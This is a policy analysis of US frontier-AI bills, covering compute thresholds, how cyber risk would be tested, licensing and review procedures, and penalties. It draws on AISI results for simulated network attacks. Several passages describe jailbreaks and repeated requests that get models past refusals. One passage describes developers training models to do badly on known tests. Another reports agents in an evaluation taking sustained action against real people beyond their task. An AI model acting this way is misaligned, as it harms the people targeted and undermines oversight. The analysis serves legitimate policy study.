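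Neither model appears to reach 10^26 operations. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, calculated above, is 9.7 × 10^24. The evidence for GLM-5.2 is indirect because its developer has not disclosed its training data, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. That article lists 40 billion active parameters for the model, and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview* traces it to GLM-5.1, an earlier model in the same line. The line began with GLM-5. The GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026) reports that this model also has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.8 × 10^24 operations. GLM-5.2 would have needed about 390 trillion more tokens to pass the threshold, nearly fourteen times the original amount.

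Two models at roughly a tenth of the threshold or less could do much of what the best closed models had done a few months earlier, and none of the three proposals would have covered either one. If the lag stays this short, a law could require thorough tests of a leading model, and a model with similar skills could still be free to download only months later.

The most dangerous hacking skills might stay with the largest models for longer than 4 to 7 months. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the much larger jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best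 performance out of the open-weight models and thought it had slightly underestimated them.

The compute threshold would have to be much lower to cover models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls slightly below even the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. A threshold low enough to cover GLM-5 would also cover Llama 3-70B, an open-weight model from April 2024 that used 7.9 × 10^24 operations and scores only 122.5 on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI has warned that regulators who use a compute threshold must either raise it over time or cope with a large number of models. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, so no single threshold is likely to stay right for long. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with at most 16 billion active parameters that matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the developer's own tests.

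### Who could change the threshold

All three proposals allow for some updating. The framework calls for regular re-evaluation of the threshold but doesn't name anyone to do it.

S.5616 would have required the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress recommended changes to the definition, "if any", at least every two years. The changes had to be based on model capabilities that could pose CBRN or cyber risks, so hacking ability could have become part of the definition. The bill calls this provision an "alternate definition", but the provision contains no definition, and Congress would have had to pass a new law for any recommendation to take effect. If S.5616 had become law the day it was introduced, the first recommendations might not have arrived until December 2026, six months after the release of GLM-5.2.

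S.2938 lets the Secretary of Energy write a new definition as a rule, but the rule takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution needs the same votes as a bill, and the president can veto it. In practice, both bills leave the decision to Congress. Under S.2938, Congress would have a finished text to vote on, but the secretary has no deadline for proposing one. The bill does require the yearly plan for Congress to take account of gains in "algorithmic efficiency", so lawmakers would at least hear about the problem.

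Congress could instead have let an agency change the number by itself. That would have been faster, but it would also have let officials bring many more companies under the law without a vote.

### Fine-tuners, open releases and foreign models

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular job. S.5616 counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer, however little fine-tuning they do. A small firm that fine-tuned one to draft insurance letters would have had to follow the federal standards on red-teaming and protecting the weights. S.2938 covers a person who "substantially modifies" a system, which might exclude the small firm, although the bill doesn't define how much modification is substantial. It also covers anyone who owns an advanced system.

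None of these proposals would apply to a criminal who fine-tunes GLM-5.2 for hacking, because the original model is too small and the extra training would be unlikely to bring its total training compute above 10^26 operations.

Since open release counts as deployment, a developer could not get around either bill by giving the weights away. The framework would go further by using licenses to set how widely a developer could share a model. A low-risk model could be licensed for open release, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers.

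S.5616's condition about access for American users would also cover foreign models, since anyone in the United States can download weights that a Chinese company has put online. But the bill calls for a review before release, when a model is not yet accessible to the public, so on a literal reading the condition is not met and the duty to evaluate the model never arises. A court would probably read the condition to include models that a developer plans to offer to Americans, because the review would otherwise be pointless. Enforcement against a foreign developer would be harder, since a company with no staff or assets in the United States could ignore a fine, and a ban would not remove copies already downloaded.

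## How cyber risk would be tested, and by whom

Developers would have run the tests themselves under S.5616, and the Energy Department would run them under S.2938. The 2024 framework does not name a tester. Whoever runs the tests has to work out how much hacking a model makes possible beyond what would have happened anyway. Researchers are much better at measuring what a model can do alone than what it adds to a person's abilities.

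### The take-home test in S.5616

The Office of Senator Hassan called the evaluation in S.5616 a "take-home test". The under secretary would have designed it with the heads of eight agencies. Any developer that wanted to release a covered model would have run the evaluation itself and submitted the results. If the under secretary chose to review the model, officials would have scored those results with standardized rubrics. The under secretary's office would have had to send the rubrics to Congress.

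The evaluation had to assess whether a model can produce outputs that pose CBRN or cyber risks "in a manner that is increased compared to baseline risk". It also had to be usable for examining the model's weights and the types of data it was trained on. Examining the training data might help in assessing cyber risk, since a large collection of attack code would be a warning sign. The weights would be much less informative, because nobody can yet determine a model's hacking ability directly from them.

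Under the bill, the under secretary would also have issued separate standards for red-teaming "and other appropriate techniques", together with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Energy Department. These standards could only cover ways to reduce the listed risks while a developer was building and training a model, including selecting and processing the data. A standard might have required developers to filter working malware out of the training data, or to have a red team attack an unfinished model every few weeks. Developers would have had to follow the standards and report that they had done so. The take-home test would have come later, when the developer wanted to release the model.

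The evaluation measures what a model can do, while the rubrics are for judging whether it has "sufficient safeguards". Suppose one model can't hack and has no safeguards, a second can hack expertly but reliably refuses to, and a third can hack expertly and will do so after a simple jailbreak. A test with the safeguards off would show that the second and third models are equally skilled. A test using ordinary requests with the safeguards on might make all three look harmless. To tell the three apart, an official would need to test their skill with the safeguards off and then try hard to get past the safeguards with them on. The bill doesn't require both, though the under secretary could have written both into the evaluation.

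Having developers run the tests themselves is practical because they have the computers and know their own models, and the government avoids most of the cost. But a developer that knows the questions in advance can train a model to do badly on them, or to refuse those requests but not similar ones. It can also put little effort into the testing.

The number of tokens a model can use in a test makes a large difference to its score. AISI normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens on each of its short hacking tasks, so that it can compare models over time. AISI explained in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that this limit understates what models can do. Without it, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate the length of task at which they start to fail. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for its simulated attacks on whole networks,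 and thought the models would do even better with more. Unless the under secretary had fixed the number of tokens, two developers with equally skilled models could have followed the same instructions and submitted very different scores.

A test result can also become outdated when a developer updates a model without renaming it. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one solved a simulated attack twice as often. S.5616 required an evaluation before release but did not specify whether a developer had to repeat it after an update.

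### What counts as an increase

For the evaluation, the under secretary would have set a level of baseline risk, defined as "a measure of the ability of a person" to create a CBRN or cyber threat without access to a covered frontier model. A model would have posed a risk in the bill's sense only if it raised that ability. This is sensible, since a model that only repeats what anyone can find with a search engine adds little danger.

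Suppose a novice and an expert each try the same attack on a test network, with and without a covered model. The success rates below are invented.

| Person | Without the model | With the model | Gain in percentage points | Ratio of success rates | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 20% | 15 | 4 | 15.8% |
| Expert | 60% | 75% | 15 | 1.25 | 37.5% |

Whether the model helps the novice or the expert more depends on which of three reasonable measures is used. In percentage points, it helps both equally. By ratio, it helps the novice far more, because the novice succeeds four times as often as before. But the expert's failure rate falls from 40% to 25%, a larger proportional cut than the novice's fall from 95% to 80%.

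The bill does not choose between them, or say whether to test novices or experts. Novices matter because there are so many of them. If 10,000 novices and 100 experts each made one attempt, the same 15-percentage-point gain in success rate would produce 1,500 extra successful attacks by novices and 15 by experts. Experts matter because they can attack targets that a novice would never reach. An under secretary might have tested novices if worried about criminal gangs, or experts if worried about foreign intelligence services.

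The text also doesn't specify how large an increase counts. Taken literally, it would include a gain of one point. A success rate also doesn't measure speed. An expert who could already break into a network in a month, but now takes a day, can attack thirty times as many targets with no change in the success rate.

The wording is also mismatched, because the baseline measures what a person can do and the evaluation measures the outputs a model can produce. An output such as a clear explanation of a software flaw helps some readers more than others. To compare the two measures, the under secretary would have had to test what people could do with the outputs or rely on experts' guesses.

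### What an attacker already has

A cyber baseline is harder to set than a biological one because attackers can already get a lot of help. Kali Linux, a free collection of hacking tools, is standard in AISI's tests. People in the baseline group should presumably have tools like these as well as a search engine.

Such a person might also have help from an AI model, because the bill's baseline excludes only covered frontier models. On a literal reading, it would include any model below the compute threshold, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, open-weight models that AISI placed several months behind the frontier. Both are cheap to use. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers could usually get it to comply by asking again a few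 times.

In another invented case, novices succeed 5% of the time with ordinary tools, 30% with a small open-weight model and 35% with a new covered model. The covered model adds 30 percentage points compared with ordinary tools, but only five compared with the open-weight model. The bill leaves the choice of comparison to the under secretary, so the same model could look dangerous or nearly harmless depending on that choice.

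The higher baseline is probably fairer, because holding back a model does little good if attackers can download something almost as capable. But that baseline would rise with every release of a better small model, so a covered model that failed the test in January might pass in December without changing. Each release could also add only a few points to the one before while the total danger grew a great deal. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If any of those models were below the threshold, they would join the baseline.

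Covered models would never join the baseline, even after years of public use. This avoids the problem of rising baselines for the largest models, because the office would compare each one with a world in which none of them existed. That comparison is slightly unrealistic. If a developer had already published a covered model's weights, every attacker could have a copy, but the office would still run the test as if they did not.

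A regulator could avoid the comparison by setting an absolute standard, as OpenAI does in its safety policy. A model reaches the company's "Critical" level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. Both conditions concern the model alone, so they also work for an AI agent that attacks on its own initiative, a case that S.5616's baseline fits badly. Words such as "many" and "hardened" still leave room for argument. A regulator using an absolute standard could also classify a model as dangerous even if attackers already had a free one that was just as capable.

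### Government testing under S.2938

S.2938 sets no baseline for what an attacker could do without the AI system being tested. Its program would collect data on the likelihood of adverse AI incidents "for a given advanced AI system". This is simpler to administer, but officials could not tell from the results whether a model made attacks possible or was merely used in attacks that would have happened anyway.

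The Energy Department would offer standardized and classified tests, in which expert red teams would try to jailbreak the models. Where feasible, independent third parties would carry out classified assessments. The program would also arrange "blind" evaluations, but the bill doesn't define "blind". It could mean that the testers don't know which company built the model, which would guard against favoritism, or that the developer doesn't know when a test is happening.

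Keeping cyber tests secret would prevent developers from training models to pass them, and would let the government use knowledge of software flaws that it would not want to publish. But outside researchers could not check classified methods, and some of a developer's own engineers might lack the clearance to read about the flaws they were supposed to fix. Under the bill, the third-party and blind assessments are meant to maintain "transparency and reliability", and classifying them would make them less transparent.

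After the tests, the department would give the developer a formal report identifying the risks and the safety measures it had evaluated. It would also recommend ways to contain a model, plan for emergencies and reduce the risks found. The bill sets no pass mark, so the report would have no automatic consequence, even if it found that a red team had used the model to break into a mock power company.

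The word "likelihood" asks a lot of such tests. Very roughly, the number of successful attacks in a year is

attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the attack then works

If criminals made 1,000 attempts, got past the safeguards 10% of the time and then succeeded in 30% of those cases, 30 attacks would succeed. A red team can estimate the two percentages in a laboratory, but not the number of attempts, which depends on how many people want to attack and how closely the developer watches its users. The department would therefore need intelligence and crime data as well as test scores.

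The 2024 framework is much narrower. Its evaluation "would only consider" whether a model has sufficient safeguards against the four named risks, so it contains neither a baseline nor a duty to measure hacking ability. An evaluator would still need to know something about that ability, because safeguards that are sufficient for a model that hacks poorly may be inadequate for one that hacks expertly. This matters more for openly released models, because the developer can no longer monitor how they are used and others can often train away their refusals. The best evidence that such a model has sufficient safeguards may be that it can't hack very well.

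### What tests of models now show

Models' results on cyber tests have improved a great deal since the senators wrote their framework. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. No model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

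Those tasks test separate skills. To test whether a model could combine them, AISI built The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack it also used to compare open-weight models. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database on a network of about 20 machines in four sections. The steps include surveying the network, stealing credentials, moving from machine to machine and working out how unfamiliar software operates. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

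The model usually runs in a simple agent program that lets it reason, use a tool, read the result and try again. The program condenses earlier work when the record gets too long for the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each one, so a model can score well without stealing the data. Partial credit helps researchers follow progress, but it would be awkward in a federal rubric because the share of steps completed does not necessarily match the harm done. A model that completes 16 of the 32 steps may have taken hundreds of passwords or nothing useful.

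The table shows how quickly the results changed in 2026.

| Simulated attack | Published | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 (16 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
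| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the simulated office network before reaching the industrial part.

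Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. By a standard calculation, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap, so the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be partly luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. A federal rubric would need to specify the number of attempts, or a developer could stop testing after a chance run of failures that made its model look less capable.

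Neither of these networks had active defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre. It represents the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on its machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The builders did not plant a way in. The model starts with access to the network but no login details, and must obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password for the research section.

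AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the network in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* notes that one GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. According to Help Net Security, the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably for its fastest run.

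AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is a fair description of the models' skill, since a better agent program, a larger budget or a human partner could all produce better results. The phrase describes the danger to a real company less well, because the testers had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and one of Windows' main password protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A fault in the network's router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Haigh said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, but he thought it perhaps likely that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help.

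Models are improving so quickly that any government that wrote a test into its rules would have trouble keeping it current. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. S.5616 allowed a year for designing its evaluation. At the February rate, models would be able to complete tasks almost six times as long by the end of that year, and the bill did not require the under secretary to update the evaluation afterwards. The Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

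### People with and without a model

AISI's network tests measure a model working alone. Help Net Security points out that they do not measure how much the model would help a human attacker, so an experiment with people is needed to directly answer the question in S.5616's baseline rule.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes one early attempt, a study of 62 volunteers at Meta. Half were experts in offensive security and half were technical staff without that expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with the search engine and Meta's model Llama 3 405B. The researchers recorded how long each volunteer took to survey the network, identify a flaw, exploit it and gain greater control of the system, and how many of these stages they completed.

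This design comes close to what the bill needs, since it tests experts and novices and measures speed as well as success. But everyone worked without the model first, so a volunteer might do better in the second hour because of practice, or worse because of fatigue. The second challenge might also be easier. A stronger design would randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same challenge, with a covered model available to only one group.

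Such a trial has to be fairly large. Researchers would need about 76 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the novices' rise from 5% to 20% in the invented example, at the usual standard of statistical significance. They would need about 152 experts in each group to have the same chance of detecting the experts' rise from 60% to 75%. That is more than 300 experts in all, and few companies could find so many skilled hackers for every new model.

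The 2026 studies are less useful for setting a baseline. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live university contest in which the organizers gave every participant an AI assistant and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. The study can therefore compare people using AI with AI alone, but not with people working without AI. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares the results of competition teams with those of one systems engineer who had no hacking experience but used an AI hacking framework. The engineer solved four of five challenges, but one person's results are not enough to set a national baseline.

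Biology researchers have thought more about this kind of experiment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that ethical approval, experiments and interpretation of the results could take weeks to months. It predicts that most such studies will recruit college students, and warns against treating any one study as a baseline for AI in general, because the systems change quickly. All of this also applies to hacking studies, in which students may be poor substitutes for a criminal gang.

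S.5616 would have made results harder to compare by splitting the experiment between two organizations. The under secretary would have established what people can do without a covered model, and the developer would have tested what its model adds. If the government had measured students one year and the company had measured its own engineers the next, much of the difference could have come from the participants rather than the model. To avoid this, both would have had to use the same tasks and recruit similar people, or the government would have had to publish a full method for the developer to copy.

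Models that act alone may partly solve this problem. If a model completes an attack in six of ten attempts without human help, a novice who can start it and give it the goal should succeed about as often. Without the model, the novice's success rate on an attack that takes an expert 20 hours is probably close to zero. No trial is needed to show a large increase, provided the novice can get past the safeguards. A trial would still be useful for measuring how much the model helps experts, who could have carried out the attack anyway.

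### Who would do the testing

The framework gave reasons for each of its four possible oversight bodies. An interagency committee could bring together specialists from across the government. The Department of Commerce could draw on NIST and on the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls. The Energy Department has powerful computers, the national laboratories and long experience with classified information. A new agency might suit risks that do not fall clearly under an existing one. Cyber defense was not the main job of either Commerce or Energy. Whichever body Congress chose would need AI scientists and engineers, as well as experts in cybersecurity and the other listed fields, whom other agencies could lend.

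S.5616 would have placed the new office in the Commerce Department and required it to coordinate with eight government bodies. Two were cyber specialists, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which knows how skilled attackers work because it also breaks into foreign networks. The other six were the Energy, Homeland Security and Health departments, the Bureau of Industry and Security, NIST and the National Nuclear Security Administration. The bill required each of the eight to lend the office at least one employee for at least a year, and required the staff to include expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The under secretary could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay, which would have helped the office compete with AI companies for engineers.

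The $50 million in the bill was an authorization, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate spending law. The bill gives a single sum and sets no period for spending it. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the 50 special hires alone would cost $12.5 million a year, a quarter of the total. Developers would have paid to run the tests, which costs little compared with staff. At the median price, AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000. Most of the office's time and money would have gone to designing new tests as the old ones stopped being useful.

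S.2938 gives the testing to the Department of Energy, which has better facilities but fewer formal links to cyber defenders. The department already has a platform, Stormbreaker, for testing how AI performs in defensive and offensive cyber tasks. Users can change one part of the set-up at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the effect, or make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The department offers Stormbreaker to utilities and grid operators, among others, which suits the bill's concern with critical infrastructure.

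The bill names no role for CISA or the NSA. The Secretary of Energy could ask them for help, but they might be too busy to give it. The bill also authorizes no money, although the department would have to start the program within 90 days and run the tests itself. Cyber experts would have to share whatever resources the department could spare with people studying very different subjects. In FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, Senator Blumenthal said a federal body should look for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. The Energy Department has no obvious expertise in the last two.

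A federal tester could build on existing work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the AI Safety Institute at NIST, already tests models for hacking ability, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows. S.5616 would have allowed the AI Safety Institute to give the new office and developers technical help and advice on reducing risks. S.2938 mentions neither CAISI nor NIST.

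Cyber tests also need a secure environment. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools a real attacker would have. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what it changed before resuming most of its work: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of every test and a review of how it designs tests. S.5616 would have sent a government hacking test to every developer with a covered model, but it has no rule for containing the model during that test. S.2938 would require the Energy Department to develop containment recommendations, but not to have them ready before testing begins.

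## From a license to a power to prohibit release

Of the three proposals, only the 2024 framework would make a developer wait for official approval before releasing a frontier model.

### A model with strong hacking skills under the framework

The license tiers in AGORA's copy of the framework range from open-source release for low-risk models to access for vetted customers or "limited public use" for riskier ones.

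Suppose a developer applies for a license for a model that can find unknown flaws in common business software and write code to exploit them. The model refuses when an ordinary user asks for this and resists most jailbreaks, but not all.

An open-release license seems out of the question, because anyone could retrain the published model to stop refusing.

Limited public use is more plausible. The developer would keep the weights, sell access over the internet, watch for suspicious requests and close the accounts that sent them. The oversight body would have to decide how many successful jailbreaks it could tolerate. The public version would also refuse to help a small software company attack its own product to find weaknesses before criminals did.

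A license for vetted customers would let the developer offer the model's full capabilities to banks, power companies and security firms whose identity it had checked. This would help defenders large enough to pass the vetting, but an attacker could still steal a customer's password or pay an employee for access.

The obvious solution is two licenses, one for a public version that refuses hacking requests and one for a version that doesn't. The framework doesn't specify whether a developer could hold both or who would do the vetting. It also sets no deadline for a decision and no route of appeal, and the model would stay unreleased if the oversight body did nothing.

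### The calendar of an S.5616 review

Under S.5616, the under secretary "may" open a review after receiving a developer's written notice and evaluation results. Officials would score the results, decide whether the developer had done enough to reduce the CBRN and cyber risks, and check that it had obeyed the rest of the law. They could ask for more material during the review. If they found insufficiently mitigated risks to national security, the under secretary could prohibit the release, but would not have to.

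A developer that lost its first review and used every remedy in turn would face this calendar.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The under secretary accepts the notice |
| 90 | Deadline for completing the review |
| 95 | Deadline for telling the developer about a ban; the developer asks for a re-review |
| 185 | Deadline for completing the re-review |
| 190 | Deadline for telling the developer the result; the developer appeals to the Secretary of Commerce |
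| 280 | Deadline for the secretary's decision |

The first review is optional, but if the developer asked for a re-review, the under secretary would have to carry it out and give it priority. The developer would also be entitled to an explanation of the ban. It could skip the re-review, appeal on day 95 and have the secretary's answer by about day 185. The bill doesn't rule out seeking a re-review and appealing at the same time.

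The office could delay these dates by sending notices back as incomplete, because the first period starts only when the under secretary accepts a notice, and the bill sets no deadline for accepting one. The bill also states no consequence if the office misses day 90. A developer might then argue that the under secretary had lost the power to ban the model, and a court would have to decide. The bill provides no appeal to a court, although companies can normally sue over a federal agency's final decision.

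### Release while a review is running

S.5616 does not expressly stop a developer from releasing a model during the review. Its prohibition covers only models that the under secretary has already banned, and the under secretary can ban a model only after a review. The developer must complete the evaluation before release and notify the under secretary, but the bill sets no waiting period after that. Read literally, it would let a company release a model the day after sending its notice. If the under secretary never opened a review, the release would remain lawful.

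The sponsors almost certainly did not want this, since they called the procedure a "pre-deployment review". Another clause in the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce set timelines for developers' duties by regulation. A rule requiring notice at least 95 days before release would close the gap, but the secretary would not have to issue one. A developer that broke such a rule would risk a daily fine but not prison, because the criminal penalty applies only to models already under a ban.

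The importance of the gap depends on how the developer releases the model. If it sells access over the internet, a ban on day 95 could still force the developer to switch the model off, because "deploy" includes providing access, but attackers would already have had three months to use it. If the developer had published the weights, the ban would achieve almost nothing.

A second gap comes after the review period. Only a developer's notice can trigger a review, which must finish within 90 days of the notice's acceptance. If criminals discovered a reliable jailbreak a year after release and started breaking into hospitals with the model, the under secretary apparently could not open a new review unless the developer released an updated version that required a fresh notice. This is a serious omission for cyber risk, because people keep finding new jailbreaks and building better tools around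 old models.

### Taking part is enough under S.2938

S.2938 requires developers to take part in the Energy Department's program to release a model, but it doesn't require the model to pass the program's tests. The tests don't have to finish before release either, so a cooperative developer could release a model on the first day of testing.

This gives the department little formal power over a release, but it may have more in practice. The bill doesn't define "participate". An energy secretary who was worried about a model could ask for more tests or more training data, and treat a refusal as a failure to participate. A judge might reject that argument, but a developer facing a fine of at least $1 million a day might delay the release rather than risk losing in court.

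In *Review*, a post on a chemical-security blog, Coyle (2025) accepted that the bill gives the department no direct oversight of developers. He still called it a "de facto regulatory scheme", because developers must provide information under threat of a penalty, and he thought it was certain to turn into active regulation. One of his reasons was that the bill doesn't forbid the department to regulate. That reason is weak, because a federal agency needs a grant of power from Congress to make binding rules, and the bill's only express rule-making power is for proposing a new definition of the covered systems. His broader point is stronger, because a company that can't sell its main product without satisfying an agency's requests is regulated in any ordinary sense.

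The bill would also give the department 90 days to set up the program, but it sets no separate starting date for the ban on release by non-participants. Read literally, the bill would stop anyone from releasing a frontier model until the program was set up, because there would be no program to join. A court would probably avoid that result.

Licensing appears again in the plan for permanent rules, which the department would have to send Congress within 360 days of enactment. The plan must recommend "licensing requirements" and certification procedures based on the test results. If the department took the full 90 days allowed to start the program, it would have nine months to gather those results and write the plan. The program would also have to develop options, which could include nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at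 most tasks and might escape their control. Congress would have to pass another law to put any of these recommendations or options into effect.

### Fines and prison

S.5616 sets a maximum fine of $1 million a day for breaking any provision of the law, whereas S.2938 makes that amount the minimum and sets no maximum.

S.2938's minimum fine could ruin a small company. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's policy framework uses annual AI revenue of $500 million as one test for a large developer. A developer with that revenue would take in about $1.4 million a day, and the minimum fine would equal nearly three quarters of that. A startup that substantially modified a frontier model and failed to answer a request from the department would face the same minimum. Under S.5616, the under secretary would have to impose a fine but could make it very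 small.

The leading developers are much larger. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so a new model that raised its revenue by 1% would more than pay for the fine. S.5616's threat of prison is much more serious for a company of that size. Anyone who knowingly released a banned model could go to prison for up to ten years, and the Attorney General could ask a federal court to enforce the law. S.2938 has neither provision. It relies on the fine and doesn't explain who would decide how far above $1 million it should go, or how.

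A House bill from July 2026 has larger penalties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes fines of up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million a day for a company that defies an emergency order to slow or shut down an AI system. The higher fine would be about 15% of daily revenue in the $50 billion example.

### Supporters and critics

Groups that wanted stronger oversight of AI praised S.5616. MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, quoted Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the bill a major step forward and a "bipartisan launchpad" for the next Congress. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), the center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, said the bill would provide a great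 deal of security at "little or no cost to innovation", and pointed to its 90-day deadline and "presumption of approval".

The presumption is real, because a developer that hears nothing may release its model. But the burden might not be small. A company that wanted to be safe from a later ban would wait out the 95 days even if it didn't have to, and customers might insist on that before building a product on the model.

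The main objection to the power to prohibit release is that a government with wide discretion to shut down models could use it against companies it dislikes or models whose content it wants to censor. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute after the 2026 midterms, makes this argument and calls for a clear threshold for government action and a hearing before a judge.

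The 2024 texts partly address Cato's objection. Both limit the evaluation to a short list of risks, so an official could not openly refuse a model because of its politics. S.5616 adds scoring rubrics that Congress would see and a duty to explain each ban. But "cyber risks to national security" is vague enough to cover almost any capable model, which would make it a convenient pretext. Neither text adequately addresses Cato's main point, the independence of the person who decides. Appeals under S.5616 go to the Secretary of Commerce, who serves the same president as the under secretary.

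The complaint from Senator Schiff's office about a "black-box" federal review would also partly apply to S.5616. The bill would have required the under secretary's office to explain a decision against a developer to that developer, but not to anyone else.

Another objection is that delay hurts defenders, who need the same skills as attackers. If a model can find a flaw in hospital software, every week of delay leaves it open to attackers who find it by other means. AISI estimates that open-weight models are only 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, so a model that spent 280 days in review, re-review and appeal might reach hospitals after criminals had downloaded a similar one.

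The framework handles this objection better than S.5616 does. The framework's tier for vetted customers would let a hospital's security team use a model that was too dangerous for the public. S.5616 has no such tier, so a ban would shut out the hospital too. The developer could still use the model on its own premises to look for flaws in other companies' software and report them. The under secretary might also hint that a restricted version would pass a re-review, and the two sides could negotiate something like a tier, but it would have been better to write the tiers into the bill.

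S.2938 would rarely delay defenders, because it doesn't hold up a cooperative developer. For the same reason, it would rarely delay attackers.

### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026, without any of these laws in place, the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Neither article names the legal power that the administration used.

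The administration had no statute on frontier AI to rely on, and the review under Executive Order 14409 is optional. The remaining possibilities are an older law written for another purpose or pressure on the company. Export controls and emergency economic powers give a president considerable discretion, and few companies want a fight with a government that both regulates them and buys from them. Threatening to withhold military contracts would have been less effective than usual, because the administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. It is unclear from the two accounts which of these the administration relied on, if any.

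A new Senate bill would require approval before any release of an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does. If that is right, the United States had something close to a license by the end of 2026, with no published standard and no statutory right of appeal. Cato criticizes the same practice as arbitrary power, arguing that the White House's use of its evaluation framework shows what happens when the executive has too much discretion.

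President Trump, by contrast, said on 14 September that existing authorities provide adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The June suspension is some evidence for this when a company complies, but it is poor evidence of what would happen if a company refused and went to court.

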